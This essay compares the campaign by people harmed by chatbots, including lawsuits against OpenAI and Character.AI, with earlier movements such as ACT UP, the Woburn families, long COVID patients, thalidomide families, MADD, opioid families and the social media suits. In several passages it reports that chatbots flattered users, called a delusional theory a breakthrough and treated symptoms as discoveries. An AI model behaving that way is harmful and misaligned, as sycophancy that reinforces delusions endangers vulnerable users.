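When activists in New York founded ACT UP in 1987, AIDS was nearly always fatal and doctors had only one approved drug against the virus, AZT. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally required years of testing before approving a drug. Some patients got around the rules through buyers clubs, which imported unapproved drugs and sold them cheaply. In July 1988 the agency's commissioner, Frank Young, announced that patients could import small quantities for their own use. This didn't satisfy ACT UP, and in October more than a thousand people demonstrated at FDA headquarters.

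Epstein shows how much the activists had studied. Mark Harrington, who had read German critical theory in college and was writing film scripts, stayed up one night listing the words he needed to understand. His list grew into a 50-page glossary for other members. Brenda Lein, who joined in San Francisco, read a foot-high stack of papers about one drug about ten times before it made sense to her. When activists met FDA officials after the demonstration, they raised a few priorities instead of reading out forty demands.

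Their most effective argument was that wider access to experimental drugs would improve the trials. Researchers feared that if patients could get a drug elsewhere, nobody would join a trial in which they might receive a placebo. Martin Delaney of Project Inform, a treatment group in San Francisco, replied that restricting access was already ruining the trials. Desperate patients cheated to get in, secretly took other drugs, shared pills in case their own were placebos, and dropped out if they learned they were taking a placebo. Delaney argued that if patients had another way to get the drug, those who still volunteered would have less reason to break the rules.

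In June 1989 Anthony Fauci, who led the government's AIDS research program, publicly backed parallel track, a plan to give promising drugs to people who couldn't or wouldn't join a trial while the trial was still running. Activists later gained seats on government advisory committees and hospital review boards, according to Joubert, but those who became experts grew apart from members who hadn't.

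Acting quickly had its own risks. In August 1989, American researchers stopped a trial of AZT in people who had HIV but no symptoms. Of roughly 500 people taking a placebo, 33 had developed AIDS, compared with 11 of a similar number on the lower dose. The FDA soon extended its approval to patients like them. British, Irish and French researchers thought about a year of follow-up was too short to be conclusive, so they continued their own trial until 1993. It found no lasting benefit from starting AZT early. The benefits of chatbot safeguards could also fade, and a company that introduced them under pressure could miss this if it stopped checking after a few good months.

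Like ACT UP, the Human Line Project takes members' stories to the press and works with researchers, but it has far fewer resources. ACT UP's New York chapter had more than 150 people at its weekly meetings and a budget of $300,000 by the end of 1988. The Human Line Project gets about 20 people on its weekly calls and relies largely on its founders' savings. Gay communities already had organizations, doctors, lawyers and fundraising experience, whereas harmed users usually had no connection to one another until after their spirals.

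AIDS activists also needed their opponents more than people harmed by chatbots do. Epstein points out that antinuclear campaigners could treat nuclear engineers as the enemy, whereas people with AIDS depended on medical researchers to find a treatment. Families suing OpenAI are closer to the antinuclear campaigners, although they need the company's data.

### The families of Woburn

Woburn is a community of about 35,000 people near Boston, with a long history of tanneries and chemical manufacturing. Residents often complained about their drinking water. The Massachusetts Department of Public Health's *A Retrospective Study of Woburn* reports that a clergyman, Bruce Young, had heard of so many children with leukemia that he asked the state to investigate. In June 1979 officials learned that industrial chemicals had contaminated two of the public wells, G and H, and closed them immediately.

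Anne Anderson and Donna Robbins, whose sons both had leukemia, formed a citizens' group with other residents after learning about the wells, according to SERC's *"A Civil Action" Summary* (2007), part of a teaching project about the case. The group therefore can't take credit for the closure, but the closure did remove the suspected danger before anyone had proved that the water caused leukemia.

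The state soon confirmed that Woburn had an excess of childhood leukemia, but explaining it was much harder. The Woburn Advisory Panel (1985), a group of experts advising the state, reported 19 cases in 15 years, when only 6 were expected. It also noted that federal investigators had examined 101 clusters of childhood leukemia and cancer since 1963 without finding the cause of any. Residents had meanwhile worked with Harvard biostatisticians on their own study, *An Analysis of Contaminated Well Water and Health Effects in Woburn* (Lagakos, Wessen and Zelen, 1986), which found higher rates of childhood leukemia among people with access to the contaminated water. The panel had seen this work before publication and was still uncertain.

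Eight families, including Anderson's and Robbins's, had sued W.R. Grace and Beatrice Foods in 1982. After a trial of nearly 80 days, the jury found Grace liable for contaminating the wells and Beatrice not liable. The judge indicated that he would order a new trial, and Grace settled. No jury decided whether the water had made the children ill. SERC reports that the US Environmental Protection Agency later found the same chemicals at five nearby properties, including those of both companies.

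A more precise study, the Massachusetts Department of Public Health's *Woburn Childhood Leukemia Follow-up Study*, took until 1997. It compared 21 children who had leukemia with 42 who didn't. The odds of leukemia were 8.33 times as high for children whose mothers had probably drunk water from the wells while pregnant. But with so few children, the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.73 to 94.67, so the data were compatible with anything from a slightly lower risk to a much higher one. The risk also rose with the estimated amount of contaminated water, which makes coincidence less likely. Outside reviewers of the draft still thought its conclusions might be too strong.

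The Woburn case shows how long it can take to prove what caused a harm. Like the families suing OpenAI, the Woburn parents went to court before the science was conclusive. They most wanted to know whether contaminated water had caused their children's leukemia, but the case ended in a settlement that left this unanswered. The chatbot cases could also settle without establishing whether the chatbots caused the harm.

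The comparison fails in two respects. Woburn had a known population, so experts could calculate that 6 cases would be normal, but nobody can yet calculate a normal number for the Human Line Project's reports. Woburn's residents also lost nothing they valued when officials closed two contaminated wells, whereas a company that withdraws a chatbot takes away something that many users like and some depend on.

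### How patients named long COVID

In early 2020 health officials said that people with mild COVID-19 usually recovered in about two weeks. On April 13 Fiona Lowenstein wrote in *The New York Times* about people whose recovery was taking much longer. Thousands of readers joined a support group run by Lowenstein's organization, Body Politic. Several members formed a research team and surveyed 640 people. Although all the researchers were ill, they published the results on May 11, nine days after starting the analysis (McCorkell, Assaf and colleagues, 2021, *Patient-Led Research Collaborative*).

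The name "long COVID" came from Elisa Perego, a patient from Lombardy in Italy who first used the hashtag #LongCovid on May 20. That month a World Health Organization (WHO) official said there was "very little evidence" of persistent symptoms. By late July the term had appeared in newspapers, medical journals and the UK Parliament, and on August 21 the WHO's director-general met patient advocates. Patient researchers also contributed to a clinical guideline that the UK issued in December. Callard and Perego (2021) argue in *How and why patients made Long Covid* that it was probably the first illness defined by patients who found one another on social media. Both have long COVID and helped to establish the term, so this is an insider's account, but the dates support it.

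Harmed chatbot users resemble long COVID patients more than they resemble the other two groups. In both cases strangers met online, noticed that their stories matched, and collected reports before most researchers were interested. *Long Covid* (Rushforth, Ladds and colleagues, 2021) draws on interviews and focus groups with 114 patients and describes how the patients used chronology, metaphor and suspense to make a strange condition convincing. Allan Brooks's story had a similar effect on James and Chad Nicholls, who recognized themselves in it.

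Callard and Perego found that patients with professional authority often reached official channels most easily. One of them, Paul Garner, a professor of infectious diseases, described his seven weeks of illness in the *British Medical Journal*, and other patients took his account to their own appointments as evidence. The Human Line Project's best-known figures are a business coach and a recruiter, who have less authority with doctors.

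Long COVID patients also had better estimates of how many people were affected. In May 2020, a large study that tracked symptoms through a phone app estimated that one COVID patient in 20 had long-term symptoms, and patients turned the figure into a hashtag. They changed the hashtag when a later estimate was one in ten. The chatbot campaign has no comparable figure, because OpenAI's estimates don't measure harm.

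The patients' research had familiar weaknesses. In the first survey, 47.8% of respondents had not been able to get a COVID test and 27.5% had tested negative. The team included both groups because tests were scarce early in the pandemic and these respondents' symptoms resembled those of people who tested positive. That was reasonable, but some of them may have had another illness. A second survey, of 3,762 people, listed 205 symptoms. It gave doctors a much fuller description of the condition, though it couldn't show how common it was.

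#### What a name can do

Patients chose the name "long COVID" partly because it left the cause of the symptoms open, whereas "AI psychosis" includes the suspected cause. The support group's word, "spiral", is more like "long COVID" because it describes how an episode develops without naming a diagnosis.

Having a good name for an illness doesn't guarantee that patients will be treated well. In 2021, McCorkell and colleagues wrote that doctors were still telling patients their symptoms came from anxiety. More than four years later, *Co-creating a social science research agenda for Long Covid* described research in which patients continued to report discrimination from health professionals and trouble getting care.

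Long COVID patients objected when doctors treated their physical symptoms as psychological, whereas harmed chatbot users mostly report a psychological injury and want doctors to take its suspected cause seriously. Long COVID patients could also speak up while they were ill, but someone in a delusional spiral usually doesn't think anything is wrong. Long COVID patients had no manufacturer to sue, so lawyers had much less influence over what they asked for.

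### Access to a product, or limits on it

AIDS activists wanted the government to let them take risks with unproven drugs, while most families in the chatbot groups want it to stop companies from exposing their children to risks. This difference affects who their allies are. Martin Delaney portrayed the FDA as Big Brother and defended the patient's right to choose. His group worked on a proposal with a conservative policy organization, and a newsletter called *AIDS Treatment News* praised a report from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Consumer protection groups were often on the other side. David Barr of ACT UP told Epstein that the activists worried about helping people who wanted to weaken drug regulation but continued anyway.

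Among the chatbot groups, keep4o, the movement to restore GPT-4o, is closest to the AIDS activists on this point. Its members mostly ask for access to a product that its maker considers risky, and they argue that adults can decide for themselves. But people with AIDS were dying and had almost no alternatives, while someone who loses GPT-4o can use another chatbot, even if they like it much less. ACT UP also pressed for better trials. Keep4o has collected surveys and testimonials, which can't show whether GPT-4o helps more people than it harms.

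Harmed adults like Brooks are somewhere in between, since they mostly want a safer ChatGPT, not a ban. AIDS activists gradually came to a similar position. In 1988 *AIDS Treatment News* wrote that finding out which treatments worked was even more important than the freedom to use them.

A version of parallel track for chatbots is conceivable. OpenAI could offer GPT-4o to adults who accept the risk and agree to let independent researchers follow their health, while separately running a proper comparison of newer models. Keep4o would probably dislike the monitoring, and the lawyers suing OpenAI would certainly object to letting people use the model.

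### Chat logs as a record of exposure

Brooks has transcripts of his conversations with the chatbot, but nobody in Woburn knew how much contaminated water each mother had drunk. The state's researchers estimated it from the mothers' addresses and a model of how much water from wells G and H reached each part of town each month. Many long COVID patients couldn't even prove that they had caught the virus.

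Chat logs give these groups an advantage over the earlier movements, especially in court. A complete log can show what ChatGPT wrote, on which day, and whether a false belief first appeared in the user's messages or in the chatbot's. It doesn't show whether the user had stopped sleeping before the conversations became strange, or what drugs they were taking. Companies can use logs too, as OpenAI did in the Raine case, and relatives may struggle to get them, as Megan Garcia did.

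Woburn's researchers had a comparison group, which the chat-log study by Moore's team lacked. A study designed like Woburn's would match each of the team's 19 users with two people of the same age who had used the same chatbot for as many hours and stayed well. If the chatbot had flattered those people just as often, sycophancy alone would be a poor explanation for the delusions. Even with this design, 19 users would be too few, because the Woburn study had 21 cases and its confidence interval was still very wide.

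### When a witness has been delusional

Sick people often struggle to be believed. *Taking embodiment seriously in public policy and practice* uses the philosophical term "testimonial injustice" for giving someone's account too little weight because of prejudice. It describes a stereotype of ill people as too confused or emotional to report their experience accurately.

Harmed users face a harder version of this problem, because many of them say that they believed something false for weeks. In Brooks's lawsuit, evidence that he was severely deluded would support his claim of injury, but it would also make it easier for OpenAI's lawyers to question his memory of what happened.

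Doubting him isn't always prejudice, because people can misremember what happened during a psychotic episode. It is fair to ask for the chat log, the hospital record or a letter from an employer, as long as those documents aren't then ignored because he had once been delusional. But they can't show why he trusted the chatbot, so a jury would still have to decide whether to believe him about that.

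The psychiatric survivor movement began in North America around 1970, among former patients who objected to how hospitals had treated them, particularly to forced treatment. One of its leaders, Judi Chamberlin, argued for patient-run services in *On Our Own* (1978). Callard and Perego credit mental health survivors with challenging diagnostic categories and developing other ways to think about distress and recovery.

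A psychiatric diagnosis didn't always stop a court from believing a former patient. Kenneth Donaldson spent almost 15 years in a Florida state hospital with a diagnosis of paranoid schizophrenia. He sued his doctors, and a jury found that they had violated his right to liberty. In 1975, in *O'Connor v. Donaldson*, the US Supreme Court held that a state can't simply confine someone who isn't dangerous and can live safely outside. The evidence showed that Donaldson had received little treatment, and his case didn't depend on proving that he had never been ill. Similarly, a chat log can show what ChatGPT wrote, whatever the user's state of mind.

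The Human Line Project shares psychiatric survivors' belief that people who have been through an experience can help others with it. But while survivors often said that doctors had dismissed what they said as a symptom, harmed users say that a chatbot treated their symptoms as discoveries. Harmed users generally agree that they were deluded, and some want more help from psychiatry.

This could lead to conflict over involuntary treatment. Some chatbot users, including Brisson's relative, were hospitalized against their will. A family may feel that this saved someone's life, while many psychiatric survivors would consider it a second harm. Keep4o is closer to the survivors on this issue, since it rejects the label "AI psychosis" and objects to software that monitors users for signs of a crisis.

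Bereaved parents seldom face such doubts, because they are describing someone else's conversations with a chatbot. A senator can invite them to testify without worrying that an opponent will ask whether they were delusional. This may help explain why the Senate heard from parents in September 2025 but not from adults like Brooks.

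## Comparison with victims' movements and mass-injury lawsuits

Bereaved parents resemble earlier victims' movements more than they resemble AIDS activists or long COVID patients. Victims' movements form around deaths or injuries that members blame on someone else, usually a company or an offender. They tend to ask for punishment, money or new rules rather than treatment.

Most injuries never lead to a public complaint. *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes* (1980–81), by William Felstiner, Richard Abel and Austin Sarat, divides the path to a complaint into naming, blaming and claiming. People name an injury when they realize that something has harmed them, blame when they hold someone else responsible, and claim when they ask that person or company for a remedy. For example, shipyard workers took it for granted that they would have trouble breathing after ten years of installing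 insulation, and they had nothing to claim for until they saw this as a disease, asbestosis.

Allan Brooks went through all three steps in 2025: he realized his discovery was false (naming), held OpenAI responsible (blaming) and sent it a formal complaint (claiming). Many others stop earlier. Someone who still believes that ChatGPT lets them talk to spirits hasn't named an injury, and someone who recovers but feels ashamed may blame only themselves. Support groups mostly help people with naming and blaming, and lawyers help with claiming. Both can also lead someone to blame a chatbot for an illness that had another cause, so a rising number of claims doesn't prove that harm is rising.

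### Thalidomide families

The German company Grünenthal began selling thalidomide, a sedative, in 1957. Pregnant women in dozens of countries took it, and roughly 10,000 children were born with severe malformations, often of the arms and legs. Their parents couldn't identify the cause on their own. In late 1961 two doctors, Widukind Lenz in Hamburg and William McBride in Sydney, separately connected the malformations to the drug, and Grünenthal withdrew it in West Germany that November.

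Those doctors had an advantage over psychiatrists who study chatbots, because such malformations were so rare that a cluster stood out, and new cases nearly stopped within a year of the withdrawal. Delusions and suicide were common long before chatbots. Researchers could similarly check whether fewer spirals began after OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, but its users moved to other models, and publicity affects how many people report harm.

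The best-known law came from the United States, where thalidomide had harmed few people. Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration, had refused to approve the drug. In July 1962, news coverage of her decision revived a stalled bill on the drug industry, and Congress passed it in October. The law required manufacturers to show in controlled studies that a new drug worked. Organized families had little to do with its passage, and this rule didn't address what had gone wrong, since thalidomide did work as a sedative.

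Compensation took much longer. British parents began suing Distillers, which had sold the drug in the UK, in 1962. In 1968 it settled with about 60 families for 40% of what they would have received if they had won in court. It then offered the remaining families a fund of £3.25 million, but only if all of them accepted. A few parents, including the art dealer David Mason, refused. *The Sunday Times* took up the families' cause in 1972, although a court stopped it from publishing an article about whether Distillers had been negligent. In 1973 Distillers agreed to pay about £20 million, roughly six times its earlier offer.

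American families suing chatbot companies have been able to publicize their allegations from the day they filed. The British case suggests that publicity can increase a settlement, and that a company may pressure families to accept a low offer as a group.

### Mothers Against Drunk Driving

In May 1980 a drunk driver with earlier convictions killed 13-year-old Cari Lightner in Fair Oaks, California. Her mother, Candace, founded Mothers Against Drunk Driving (MADD) that year. Nobody doubted that drunk driving killed people, so MADD could focus on who was to blame. Its members objected to calling these deaths accidents and presented them as crimes.

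California toughened its penalties for drunk driving in 1981. In 1984 Congress threatened to withhold some highway money from states that let people under 21 buy alcohol, and by 1988 every state had complied. Congress used the same method in 2000 to make 0.08% the standard blood alcohol limit for drivers.

Researchers still disagree about how many lives were saved by the laws MADD campaigned for. US government data show that deaths in crashes involving a driver whose blood alcohol was 0.08% or higher fell from about 21,000 in 1982 to about 10,000 in 2019. Safer cars and wider seat belt use should have reduced other traffic deaths too, but those rose from about 23,000 to 26,000, so something specific to drinking probably changed. It may have been the laws, or a wider change in attitudes that MADD contributed to but didn't start.

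The effect of the drinking age is even less certain. The federal government credits it with saving hundreds of lives a year, but economists Jeffrey Miron and Elina Tetelbaum concluded in 2009 that it had little lasting effect in states that adopted it under federal pressure. Drunk-driving deaths rose again after 2019, to about 13,500 in 2022.

The two sides could at least argue over an annual count of deaths. Nobody keeps a comparable count for chatbots, so it will be hard to tell whether California's SB 243 or any other chatbot law works.

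MADD mainly blamed individual drivers. The sociologist Joseph Gusfield argued in 1981 that blaming drivers drew attention away from other causes, such as car design and the lack of alternatives to driving. Most families in the chatbot groups instead blame the manufacturer, while OpenAI points to what the user did.

### Opioid families and the Purdue bankruptcy

Purdue Pharma introduced OxyContin, a strong opioid painkiller, in 1996 and told doctors that its slow release made abuse less likely. By 2000, officials in Maine and Appalachia were warning about addiction and overdoses. After his 18-year-old son died in 2001, Ed Bisch set up a website. Other bereaved families found him through it, and some later protested together outside court.

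These families had trouble convincing others that Purdue was to blame. In a 2001 email, Purdue's president, Richard Sackler, wrote that the company should "hammer on the abusers in every way possible". In the Raine case, OpenAI also puts responsibility on the user by arguing misuse, though in much milder terms.

Purdue filed for bankruptcy in September 2019 while facing thousands of lawsuits, many from states and cities. Under its first plan, the Sackler family, who owned the company, would have paid billions of dollars in return for protection from further suits. In June 2024 the US Supreme Court ruled, 5 to 4, that a bankruptcy court can't give that protection to people who haven't filed for bankruptcy themselves, unless the claimants agree.

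In November 2025, a judge approved a new plan worth about $7.4 billion. Individuals were to share about $865 million, or 12%, and most of the rest was to go to governments to fight the opioid crisis. According to news reports, payments were expected to be about $8,000 or $16,000 before legal fees, depending on how long someone had taken the drug. Claimants had to show that they or their relative had a prescription, which excluded many families.

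Character.AI is now bankrupt too, and the 2024 ruling should help families with claims against it because its bankruptcy plan can't free Google or the company's founders from those claims without the families' consent. The rule about prescriptions suggests that families who can't get a child's chat log may struggle to prove their claims.

### Parents who sued social media companies

The parents suing social media companies are the chatbot families' closest predecessors, and the two groups share some lawyers. Matthew Bergman spent years representing people with asbestos diseases before he founded the Social Media Victims Law Center. Mark Lanier led the first Los Angeles trial over social media addiction, and Rachel Lanier, co-lead counsel in the ChatGPT cases, works at the firm he founded. Common Sense Media has campaigned on both social media and chatbots.

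The death of Molly Russell, a British 14-year-old, in November 2017 was one of the first to attract wide attention. A coroner concluded in 2022 that online content about depression and self-harm had contributed to it. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, released the company's internal research on teenagers' mental health. Within months, American families began suing over compulsive use.

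Section 230 was the main legal obstacle, because other people had posted most of what the children saw. The families' lawyers therefore focused on how the companies had designed their products. They could cite a 2021 decision in which a federal appeals court let parents whose sons had died in a car crash sue Snap over a filter that displayed a user's speed. Snap had made the filter itself, so Section 230 didn't protect the company. Megan Garcia's lawyers later made a similar argument about Character.AI.

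#### The K.G.M. verdict

K.G.M., a young woman known in court by her initials, started using YouTube at 6 and Snapchat at 11. She sued four companies in 2023, when she was 17. She alleged that infinite scrolling, autoplay and recommendations had made her use their apps compulsively, and that this led to anxiety, depression and a distorted view of her body. Snap and TikTok settled before the trial. Meta attributed her problems to turmoil in her family, and YouTube said it wasn't social media.

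On March 25, 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google negligent in designing and operating their platforms and decided that they should have warned that the platforms could harm young users, according to Claims Journal's *Snap Finalizing Settlement to Avoid LA Trial on Addiction Claims* (2026). The jury awarded the plaintiff $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages. It held Meta 70% responsible, so Meta's share was $4.2 million and Google's was $1.8 million.

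The verdict was encouraging for chatbot claimants in several ways. The jury held the companies responsible even though it had heard about other possible causes, so OpenAI can't assume that jurors will blame a user's earlier illness instead of ChatGPT. The verdict was for negligence, so the Raines could win on the same basis even if the judge accepts OpenAI's argument that ChatGPT is a service. By the time of the trial, K.G.M. was an adult suing over a psychological injury, as Brooks is. But she started using the apps as a small child, and a jury may have less sympathy for a man who started talking to ChatGPT in middle age.

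A $6 million verdict is trivial for Meta unless other plaintiffs can expect similar awards. *Social Media Addiction Cases Are Settling Before Trial. What Does It Mean?* (Bansal, 2026) counts more than 3,000 cases in the same California proceeding. At $6 million each, they would cost $18 billion. Many are probably worth far less, but the calculation shows why the companies worry about early trials. The 33 suits in the ChatGPT proceeding would cost $198 million at that rate, which puts much less pressure on OpenAI.

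K.G.M. waited two years and eight months for her verdict. If the Raines' case took as long, theirs would come in April 2028.

#### The paint-drying objection

Techdirt's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta* (2026) argues that a platform's design can't be separated from its content. Mike Masnick imagines an Instagram with the same scrolling, recommendations and notifications, in which every post is a video of paint drying. He argues that nobody would become addicted to it, and concludes that the real complaint is about other people's posts, for which Section 230 protects the company.

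Features and posts can cause an injury together, so the features may be harmful even though Masnick is right that they do little without interesting posts. Similarly, a slot machine's design affects how long people play, even though the machine would be dull if it never paid out.

His objection is weaker when applied to ChatGPT. Even a chatbot that could discuss only paint might tell a user that his theory of drying was a historic breakthrough, store it in memory and praise it again the next day. Sycophantic replies are also the company's own output rather than posts by strangers, though the free-speech objection remains.

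#### Appeals and abandoned trials

In June the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026). Both companies have appealed, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). The appeals matter to families suing OpenAI because a published decision on liability for design would bind the judge in the ChatGPT proceeding, and it could come before any of those cases reaches a jury. A loss for K.G.M. could therefore hurt their claims too.

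A California appeals court ruled that four school districts, from California, Florida, Washington and Rhode Island, can't pursue negligence and nuisance claims over social media's effects on children's mental health, according to Law360's *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits*. Schools are only indirectly affected by that harm. Some relatives of chatbot users could face a similar problem if they sued over their own losses, such as the end of a marriage.

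No second Los Angeles jury has given a verdict. In the summer of 2026, Snap, TikTok and YouTube settled with a plaintiff known as R.K.C., who then dropped the remaining claims against Meta (Kitson, 2026, *Snap settles US social media trial days after Meta*). The next trial was to combine the cases of K.D.B., 18, and S.J., 16, who both blamed heavy social media use for depression, anxiety and eating disorders. TikTok and YouTube settled first. Meta settled with both teenagers in October (CBS News, 2026, *Meta settles lawsuit alleging that social media is addictive, averting November trial*), and Snap followed on November 2, during jury selection. The terms are confidential.

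Causation is still the companies' best defense. Gregory Dickinson, a law professor whom Bansal interviewed, thinks the companies are settling even cases they might win, because the causation argument is subtle and jurors dislike the companies. Settling also keeps internal documents private and executives off the witness stand. Plaintiffs also have reasons to avoid a trial. In the social media cases, the two sides argued about whether jurors should hear of alleged domestic violence in the teenagers' homes, according to Law360's *Social Media Cos., Teens Spar Over Evidence Ahead Of Trials*. Families suing chatbot companies can expect similar questions about their private lives.

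These settlements defeat much of the purpose of a bellwether trial. Eric Goldman compares bellwethers to statistical sampling and points out that nobody learns what the other cases are worth if the sampled ones settle. OpenAI could likewise settle with the families who have the strongest evidence just before their trials. Those families would be compensated, but someone with a less typical case, like Brooks, would have no verdict to cite.

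#### Meta's settlement with the states

Twenty-nine states sued Meta in 2023, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Opening arguments set to begin in Meta's federal trial over child safety* (2026). Four of them, California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey, went to trial first, in August 2026. Law360's *Judge Decries 'Extreme' Penalty Bids In Social Media MDL* reports that the judge called the states' proposed penalty of $1.4 trillion "unreasonable" and said that Meta's proposal of $4 million wasn't even a slap on the hand.

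Meta settled with 52 attorneys general on August 26 without admitting wrongdoing. Instagram's chief, Adam Mosseri, had testified the day before, and Mark Zuckerberg was due to testify. Meta will pay at least $12 billion, and another $5 billion if the states get its competitors to make similar commitments, according to *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions* (Keller, 2026). Most reports give the maximum as $17.1 billion or round it to $17 billion. Totals of about $18 billion include a separate agreement with Texas, which the American Enterprise Institute's *Meta's Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026) also covers.

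The company also agreed to change Instagram and Facebook for users under 18. *Meta's Multibillion-Dollar Settlement Left a Lot to Be Desired* (Shahid, 2026) lists the main changes. Teenagers get two hours a day unless a parent changes the limit. They can't use the apps from midnight to 6 a.m. or receive push notifications while at school, and they can choose a feed that isn't personalized. Shahid, who works for Tech Justice Law, rejects the popular comparison with the 1998 settlement in which cigarette companies agreed to pay states more than $200 billion.

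Supporters see the deal as proof that lawsuits work. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) quotes James Steyer of Common Sense Media, who said it showed that "the prospect of paying real money works". Others worry about how the states won. *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids* (Jackson, 2026) reports the objection that some concessions would have been unconstitutional if a law or court had imposed them. A settlement avoids that problem because the company consents, but the users whose access it limits have no say.

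Keller found no precedent for a company paying state officials to impose rules on its competitors. In September TikTok made a similar agreement with Alabama, which gets $116.2 million at first and another $183.8 million if enough other attorneys general settle with TikTok. If OpenAI offered such terms, states would have a financial reason to press Google and Anthropic for the same safeguards. Many families would like every chatbot to follow the same rules, but officials could choose rules because OpenAI had paid for them.

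States can also win at trial. The day before the K.G.M. verdict, a New Mexico jury found Meta liable for harm to children. Kitson puts the combined penalty at $942 million.

The Meta settlement suggests that the nine states now suing OpenAI may get design changes before any private plaintiff does. Those changes could help children whose families never sue, but families harmed by chatbots might have no part in the negotiations. Olivia Konar, whose sister died at 17, stood outside the Meta trial with a banner naming young people whose deaths advocates attribute to social media. Families like hers helped keep attention on the case, but the attorneys general decided when to settle. The settlement didn't end private suits, and K.D.B. and S.J. were still preparing for trial two months later.

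### Have chatbot families moved faster?

Families of people harmed by chatbots seem to have moved faster than most earlier victims' groups. Times in the table start from the first known injury, or from a well-documented early one when the first is unclear.

| Campaign | Starting point | First suit | First law | First payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thalidomide | Affected baby born in December 1956 | 1962 (about 6 years) | US drug testing law, October 1962 (6 years) | Distillers settlement, 1968 (about 12 years) |
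| Drunk driving | Cari Lightner's death, May 1980 | Not central to MADD | California penalties, 1981 (about 1 year) | Not central to MADD |
| Opioids | Warnings about OxyContin, by 2000 | 2001 (about 1 year) | Federal funding for prescription tracking, 2005 (5 years) | Purdue's payment to West Virginia, 2004 (4 years) |
| Social media | Molly Russell's death, November 2017 | Suits over compulsive use, January 2022 (4 years) | California design law, September 2022 (5 years) | Settlements with K.G.M., by January 2026 (8 years) |
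| Chatbots | Sewell Setzer's death, February 2024 | October 2024 (8 months) | SB 243, October 2025 (20 months) | Settlements agreed January 2026 (23 months) |

On these dates, only MADD got a law sooner. But the results depend heavily on where the count starts. In March 2023 the Belgian press reported on a man whose widow blamed a chatbot for his suicide. Starting there adds 11 months to each of the chatbot figures, but they are still much shorter than those for social media. The thalidomide figure changes more, because the first victim was born before the drug went on sale and nobody recognized the cause for almost five years. Counting from November 1961, when Grünenthal withdrew the drug, the American law took 11 months, which is faster than the chatbot families managed.

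MADD's short timeline is also partly misleading, because New York had banned drunk driving in 1910 and people had been dying in drunk-driving crashes for decades before Candace Lightner began organizing.

The outcomes being compared also differ. The 1962 drug law changed how companies test medicines, whereas SB 243 mostly requires notices, reminders and a safety protocol. A federal judge blocked California's social media design law in 2023. Purdue's 2004 payment went to West Virginia rather than to bereaved families, and families who settled with Character.AI may not get all the money the company promised.

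The chatbot campaign also had a head start, since its lawyers and many legislators already knew the social media cases. If chatbots are the next stage of the social media campaign, its timeline should start with Molly Russell's case or earlier, and its speed looks less remarkable. All of these campaigns became famous at least partly because they achieved something. Groups that tried for years and failed would make a fairer comparison, but they are much harder to find.

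The final table applies the measures used for the patient movements to all eight campaigns.

| Campaign | How members met | Did experts recognize the injury? | Who produced the evidence | Main opponent | Who paid | First policy change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDS activists | Gay organizations | Yes | Medical researchers, later with activists' advice | Drug regulators and research officials | Community fundraising | Permission to import unapproved drugs, 1988 |
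| Woburn families | As neighbors | Leukemia yes, its cause no | State officials; Harvard statisticians with residents | Two companies | Lawyers; the state for its studies | Hard to identify |
| Long COVID patients | Social media and an online group | Not at first | Patients, then researchers too | Skeptical doctors and officials | Patients, through unpaid work | British clinical guideline, 2020 |
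| Thalidomide families | Parents' societies | Yes, but not its cause until 1961 | Doctors | Drug companies | Families and supporters | US drug testing law, 1962 |
| MADD | Local chapters and press coverage | Yes | Government crash data | Drunk drivers and lenient courts | Mainly donations and grants | Tougher California penalties, 1981 |
| Opioid families | Websites and protests | Yes, but many blamed users | Doctors, investigators and company documents | Purdue and the Sacklers | Families; states for their own suits | Funding for prescription tracking, 2005 |
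| Social media parents | Lawyers and parents' groups | Depression yes, its cause disputed | Researchers and company documents | Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap | Law firms and child-safety groups | California design law, 2022, later blocked |
| Chatbot campaign | Reddit, press coverage and lawyers | "AI psychosis" is not a diagnosis | Researchers, using reports and chat logs | Chatbot companies | Founders' savings, law firms and child-safety groups | SB 243, 2025 |
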